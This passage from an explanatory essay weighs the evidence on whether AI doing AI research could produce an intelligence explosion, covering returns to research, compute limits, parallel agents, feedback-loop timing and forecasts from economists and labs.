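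Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. The first uses better data, but allowing for the size of the leading models changed the result, which should not have happened if its model were right. The second has a more serious problem, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Both estimates also come from years when people did nearly all the research, so applying them to a lab with a thousand times as much labour means extrapolating far beyond the data.

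A better guide may be how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If researchers can rely on experiments a thousandth of the full size, the same compute can run a thousand times as many. Scaling laws already allow some such predictions. Whitfill and Wu's model holds this ability constant. If AI researchers became steadily better at it, a fixed supply of compute would limit them less and less.

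### Speed and intelligence

Even if nothing slowed the research down, the speed-doubling argument would show only that machines become faster. Hutter distinguished this *speed explosion* from an *intelligence explosion*. He imagined a virtual world whose inhabitants are computer programs. If a faster computer sped up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, they would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. The people outside would not seem any less intelligent to them. Similarly, if two programs always give the same answers, the faster one is not obviously more intelligent.

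A common objection to the runaway argument is that a dog whose brain ran a million times faster would react sooner but probably still wouldn't learn algebra, however much time it had. People differ from dogs in what they can think, as well as in how quickly they think.

This is a good objection to the claim that speed alone produces greater intelligence, but it is weaker against the speed-doubling argument, which starts with machines that can already do research as well as people. A human-level researcher who thinks a thousand times faster does a thousand years of thinking in one year, and human research has achieved a great deal in a thousand years. Speed can also improve a program's decisions if the program uses the time well, as a chess program does when it searches deeper. Hutter noted that many AI methods give better results with more compute but often level off below the best possible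 result on realistic learning problems.

An agent that thinks faster can also run out of information. If its environment doesn't speed up too, it gets fewer new observations for each hour of thought. For a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster, waiting a day for a result feels like waiting nearly three years. The first few weeks of thinking may improve the next experiment a lot, but the last few probably won't.

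### Many copies working in parallel

Developers can also use extra compute to run more copies of an AI system at the same speed. Hutter thought a larger society of programs might invent things faster, but none of its members would become more intelligent. He saw no clear sign that involving more individuals in a decision makes the outcome more intelligent.

The order of the work limits how much time extra agents can save. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, treats a task as a network of steps, where each step can start only after the steps it depends on are finished. If a task has 100 one-hour steps and 20 of them must be done in sequence, a single agent needs 100 hours, and no number of agents can finish in less than 20.

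Agents also duplicate each other's work. Clark summarises an analysis by Toby Ord, who found that running ten times as many agents brings the same gain as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent to reach the same performance. Each therefore used about half as many as the single agent, so by working in parallel they could in theory finish in half the time. Economists find a similar loss when more people work on the same research. Ord had hoped the loss would be larger for AI agents, because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely.

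Naam also thinks that parallel agents are mainly useful for speed. He argues that on harder problems, the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems. According to Naam, studies that predict an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from parallel agents than experiments have found. But he admits that there are fewer experiments than he would like and that his conclusion may change.

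Probability explains part of this pattern. If each agent works alone and has a 1% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 agents and 99% with about 460. Adding more agents after that makes almost no difference. If a single agent has no chance of solving the problem, a billion separate attempts will fail too.

Agents that share their findings can do better than agents working separately. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents had a shared folder and no fixed roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a test that requires solving unfamiliar problems, a group matched four times as many agents working separately, and the advantage grew with group size. Some groups reliably solved a task that no single agent could solve. In another test, agents had to write the smallest possible program that recognises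 handwritten digits. Four communicating agents wrote one of 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best single agent and 2,461 for the best earlier solution by people. However, separate agents sometimes did better when compute was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress.

Discussion between agents can also make decisions worse. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic in which four agents had to agree on a choice. The evidence shared by all four favored the wrong option, and only one or a few of them knew the facts that favored the right one. Groups from most model families chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of runs, although a single agent with all the evidence was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of runs, so this weakness may not last.

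The most impressive result from parallel agents so far is in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time, which settled a question open for roughly 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2026), they found the proof in 88 hours, and putting it into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify took another 17. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens.

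A single agent writing at the same speed would need about 100 years to produce that many tokens. If Ord's rule holds for groups this large, 10,000 agents achieve only as much as one agent using about 80 to 600 times as many tokens as each of them. One agent could therefore have done the same work with far fewer tokens, but it would still have needed between ten months and six years. The group's speed was expensive, since 130 billion tokens would cost about $6.5 million at the public price Willison uses for GPT-6 Astra.

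The proof is strong evidence that a large group of agents can solve an extremely hard problem, but it doesn't show how much the group's size contributed. OpenAI used a new internal model, which it described as a step change in performance, and did not report a comparison with fewer agents. The company also started after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions with a prize of $1 million each. It later connected the rumours to Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but even a rumour that a problem has a solution makes spending millions of dollars to look for one more attractive.

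Mathematics also suits large groups of agents unusually well, because they can check each part of a proof by reasoning alone, without waiting for a laboratory experiment or a training run. Even so, OpenAI's effort covered all the open Millennium Prize problems, and one of them, P versus NP, remains unsolved.

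## Whether AI that improves AI can outrun diminishing returns

Writing for Princeton CITP in 2018, Ed Felten supposed that the rate of improvement rises with the logarithm of the designer's intelligence. A machine whose intelligence went from 1,000 to 1,000,000 would then improve its successors only twice as fast as before.

Suppose intelligence starts just below 3 and grows each year by its own natural logarithm. It reaches about 26 after 10 years, 500 after 100 years and 7,800 after 1,000 years. Each tenfold increase in time multiplies intelligence by 16 to 19, compared with about 10 under linear growth. Felten added that even exponential growth isn't necessarily an explosion, since a savings account that pays 1% interest also grows exponentially.

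Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a bleaker case, although he argues for an explosion himself. In this case the total improvement, not only its rate, is the logarithm of the work invested. With base-10 logarithms, an AI that invests 1,000 units of work gains 3 units of ability. If it reinvests those 3 units, its total gain rises only to log 1,003, or about 3.001, so progress has practically stopped.

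Both cases describe a single mind that gets better at thinking. A lab can also use more efficient software to run more AI researchers. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how much more work the next doubling takes.

### How long each doubling takes

Let S be software efficiency, measured by how much AI work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let R be the total research effort so far. Suppose that

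S = k × R^r,

where k is a constant and r is the returns to research. When R doubles once, S doubles r times.

To double S, researchers must multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of S also doubles the work done per month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

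| r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | First five doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 2.8 months | 3.3 months |
| 1 | 1 | 5 months | 10 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 months | 53 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 31 months | 85 years |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which each AI writes one research paper a month and it takes two papers to double the AI workforce for the first time. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and if that pattern continued, all later doublings would happen within eight months of the start. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows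 faster than the difficulty.

No real process could fit infinitely many doublings into eight months, because r must fall to zero as software approaches the best that the hardware allows. Progress that eventually fizzles can still be fast at first. With r at 0.7, efficiency would rise 32-fold in the first ten months, while recent trends in physical compute and algorithms imply that effective compute grows about 15-fold a year.

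A benchmark can show logarithmic returns whether r is above or below 1. Suppose each doubling of efficiency adds 5 points to a test score. Ten doublings then add 50 points whatever r is, but they take about three months if r is 2 and 85 years if r is 0.5. Felten's chess graph plots ratings against dates and does not show how much work the programmers did. Epoch AI used efficiency and research effort to estimate r for computer chess and got 0.8, not far below 1.

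The shape of the benchmark curve still matters if running more copies of a model can't make up for its limited ability. Ten thousand copies of a model that can't think of a certain idea may never find it. If research depends on such ideas, and ability rises only with the logarithm of efficiency, progress could be closer to Felten's curve than to the table.

### Estimates of r

When efficiency and total research effort both grow exponentially, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every year and total effort doubles every two years, r is 2. Researchers can therefore estimate r from human research, before AI does any of the work.

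The estimate that Forethought considers most relevant comes from image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of the best methods doubled about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of researchers and put r at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. It also estimated r for four other fields.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
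| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using training data) | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Logic puzzles such as 3-SAT | 3.5 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

A rougher estimate covers algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, though counting graduates is a poor way to measure research on algorithms.

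Forethought adjusted the estimates upwards because they miss some kinds of progress. Better prompting and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, and new abilities can be worth more than doing old tasks with less computing power. Each of these might double r, so Forethought's best guess for r was 1 to 4.

The original estimates come from decades in which researchers had more computing power every year, so better hardware may explain some of their discoveries. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would also miss the easy discoveries that come each time larger training runs become possible. For these reasons, Forethought lowered its best guess to between 0.5 and 2. In the table of doubling times, a thousandfold improvement takes 85 years at 0.5 and just over three months at 2.

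Other weaknesses make even this range uncertain. Counting researchers captures little about their skill or how they divide their time. The image-recognition figure measures the compute needed to train a model, while the number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on the compute needed to use one. The two adjustments for missing progress are guesses. The Whitfill and Wu estimates also don't settle how much a fixed supply of compute would limit research.

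### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists have found that research gets harder in many industries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Nicholas Bloom and others showing that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. If the number of researchers had stayed constant, progress would have slowed.

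This finding is often used against the idea of an intelligence explosion, but it is compatible with r above 1. At r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more work than the last, so ideas still get harder to find. Computer chips are an example. Forethought reports that each doubling of total research spending has historically halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022, though these figures may be too high. Chip research did not lead to runaway growth because better chips did not automatically supply more chip designers, whom people had to hire and train.

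AI could change this by turning better software directly into more researchers. The finding that ideas are getting harder to find is then evidence about the size of r, but it can't show by itself that r is below 1.

### Algorithms that need more compute

Some new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In November 2026, Tom Davidson, who also worked on Forethought's 2025 paper, considered whether this makes estimates of r too high. If researchers discover a method and then use it in a training run with a thousand times more compute, they may credit it with a gain it would not have brought at the original scale.

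Davidson gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the newer model, so the company calculates that its methods have become 3.3 times as efficient. During a software-only explosion, however, compute would stay roughly constant, so the company should test its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. With 10²⁵ FLOP, they might match what the old methods achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would make them only 2.5 times as efficient.

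Davidson expects the real error to be small because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute does not grow much in between. But even a small error matters when r is close to 1. Since r depends on the logarithm of the gain, correcting the gain from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers r by about 24%. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, changing the prediction from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

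There is evidence that scale matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis which found that pretraining methods improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. In an extreme version of this pattern, better algorithms bring no gain until a lab has enough compute to use them. The pattern might also come from researchers' choices. While compute was growing quickly, they had good reason to look for methods that suited larger training runs. If compute stopped growing, they would look for methods that work at the existing scale, and nobody knows how many of those remain to be found.

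### The strength of the loop in 2026

Forethought's model starts at the point when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already helps enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute, which they call a *self-sustaining acceleration*. They point out that automating all AI research would not guarantee one, because each improvement might still help too little with the next.

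They assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that research effort does too, since both staff and chips at leading labs have roughly tripled each year. This gives an r of 1. They then compared scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with training compute and found that an extra point corresponds to about 15% more effective compute. For the loop to sustain itself, a model that scores one point higher must therefore make research at least 15% more productive.

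Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came over the 16 points, it works out to 9% per point, well below the required 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, so the real gain per point is probably even lower.

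Reasonable changes to this rough calculation can reverse the answer. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting everything labs do to improve their models. If research effort still only triples, r becomes 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% per point, which a fourfold speed-up would exceed but a twofold one would not. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight points, it would average 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

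Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Under the model he uses, from Cunningham and colleagues, a shortfall that large would mean AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. This is close to the lower end of the 1.4 to 2 times gains that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

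Naam also argues that labs already need exponentially more resources to maintain the current pace, and that they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. In that case, even a large boost from AI would not accelerate progress. He still expects AI to advance much faster than almost any other technology, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. He wrote in September 2026, two months before OpenAI reported the acceleration in its pretraining loss.

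### Temporary and narrow accelerations

Cunningham and colleagues think progress is likely to speed up for a while and then slow down again if AI is good at improving only some parts of the work. By Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two equally costly steps in training a model, the total cost can fall by at most half. Some methods are also close to their limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed, rewriting the program can at most double its speed.

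AI might also get much better at AI research without improving as much at other work. Labs can check automatically whether a change makes a training run faster, but not whether a model gives wise advice. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in mathematics, software and other easily checked tasks than across the whole economy. Methods discovered through that progress could still help with other tasks, for example by letting models learn from fewer examples.

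Companies can also spend the money they earn from better AI on chips, data and more research. This second loop can keep growth going when growth from software research alone would die out. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. Growth in the simulation became infinite within six years. The result depends on both loops staying strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In practice, companies would have to build power stations and chip factories, and local opposition is already getting some data centres cancelled, including at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

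### The time it takes to go around the loop

The first nuclear reactor shows why the speed of a feedback loop matters as well as its strength. Yudkowsky describes how Enrico Fermi's team built it in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and because this was above 1, the reaction grew. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly only because a few of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If every neutron had been released immediately, the same multiplication would have doubled their number every tenth of a second.

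*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a similar number for AI. The number compares how strongly improvements feed into later improvements with how quickly further progress gets harder. If it is above 1, the effect of each improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. Making people more productive can speed up progress without changing this number, so fast progress doesn't prove that there is a runaway loop. The number can also rise above 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

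In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) argues that economists' models have neglected the delay between a discovery and an AI that benefits from it. Many models treat improvement as continuous, so an AI benefits from each discovery immediately. In reality, a lab may have to train a new model first. Ord calls the time for one round of AI improving AI the *generation time*.

Suppose each generation takes six months and squares the ability of the last. Starting from 2, ability reaches 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 after two years. This is faster than any exponential, but ability is still finite on every date. It can become infinite by a certain date only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that their total is finite. For example, if generations take 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on shrink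 too slowly, because their total grows without limit.

Different improvements have different generation times. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, while a better pretraining method takes months to yield results and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements if the slow parts do not change. Forethought argues that labs could shorten the slow loops too. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a lab could train a model with ten times as much effective compute in a third of the time. Ord thinks the loops would eventually reach a minimum length.

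In the scenario he finds most plausible, progress is exponential while people do the research, then accelerates as AI takes over and shortens each generation. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and it finally levels off as AI approaches some limit.

Ord's result rules out infinite gains, which few people in the field expect anyway. Enormous gains in a short time remain possible, because one generation can contain many doublings. Even if AI made research ten times faster and then stopped accelerating it, the world would still get ten years of progress every year, which Ord considers dangerous.

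The result also means that measuring accelerating progress cannot prove a singularity is coming. Ord shows that AI could improve by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue that pattern forever without a singularity, though many forecasters would conclude from those figures that growth was heading for one. A measurement of r above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, but r may change before the next generation arrives. He suggests that companies report their generation times, which would be easier to measure than intelligence.

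### Yudkowsky's case for an explosion

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the strongest theoretical case that AI can outrun diminishing returns. He asks how much more capable a mind becomes when it uses its ability to improve itself. Humans have built agriculture, science and computers, but have never been able to use them to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better basic thinking methods. An AI could improve itself in all these ways. He therefore expects its growth to be much steeper than that of human civilisation, which has been roughly exponential in recent decades.

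Yudkowsky also appeals to evolution. If each step in intelligence took exponentially more work, we might expect going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* to have taken ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. Yudkowsky calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified. It is some evidence that gains in intelligence did not become drastically harder at the human level, but evolution works by selecting among random changes, so it is weak evidence about how hard the next step would be for an engineer.

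François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, took the opposite view in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and tools, so improving a brain alone achieves little. In his view, science already improves itself, since better knowledge produces better instruments and methods, yet its progress has been linear because whenever one part of such a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. Physics, he judged, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the 50 years before.

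Chollet claimed that no complex system in the real world keeps growing exponentially. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has done so, as people found ways around its bottlenecks. This is a good answer to the general claim, but the economy also gained workers and machines, so its growth doesn't show what an AI could achieve with a fixed number of chips.

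His other main example was AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed all the knowledge of the game that people had built up over many generations. A culture's accumulated knowledge therefore need not limit a machine. But AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games, each with a clear winner, while AI researchers have to wait for experiments and often disagree about what the results mean.

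Chollet had also written that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster but who had the same computers. He guessed that progress would speed up only 50-fold, because the researchers would have to run smaller experiments. His guess falls within the wide range of results that the Whitfill and Wu formula allows, but no evidence in 2017 could confirm it.

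The two disagreed less about the progress of science than the tone of their exchange suggests. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that progress had been linear in recent history, but he blamed human bureaucracy and the fact that every new scientist must start learning from scratch. An AI would avoid the second problem because it can copy what it knows. The history of science is a poor guide to r for AI researchers if Yudkowsky is right, but a good one if research slowed down because the remaining ideas are harder.

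### Evidence from inside the labs

AI now does some AI research, but most of the evidence so far measures how much labs use it or how useful their staff find it. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI evidently thinks this money is well spent, but the chart doesn't show how much faster its research became. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the extra code did not necessarily bring more progress.

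The Anthropic-commissioned METR study described earlier comes closer to measuring the speed of research. It attributed a speed-up of about 1.8 times in the company's progress on benchmarks to AI programming help. This is enough to contradict Chollet's claim that brains were never a bottleneck. But spread over the 16 points that Cunningham and colleagues considered, it would amount to less than 4% per point, about a quarter of what their model requires.

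Sceptics have long argued that AI lacks the judgement to do research well. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a response to Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues' forecast *AI 2027*, described machine learning research as messy work that depends on studying data and following intuitions. It predicted that AI would be good at optimising narrow scores but much worse at finding ideas that change the field. It also argued that progress depended too much on growing compute to become a self-sustaining loop.

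One reader objected that *AI 2027* assumes AI will become better than people at the whole job, including the messy parts. In the reader's account of the scenario, 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 40 times as fast as a person, do the work of 8 million people but make AI research only about 25 times faster, so the forecast already includes steep diminishing returns to labour. The main disagreement is about how soon AI will be able to replace the best researchers and how much further it will improve after that.

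A recent test of research judgement supports the reader's view. Cunningham and colleagues report that in an Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. They also report that in the labs' own tests, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems.

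Forecasters are uncertain about the outcome. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028.

Clark's forecast is about full automation, so it could come true even if r is below 1 and progress later fizzles out. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill, two of the economists behind the 2026 model, looked at possible bottlenecks, including data, compute and the narrowness of AI's skills. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.
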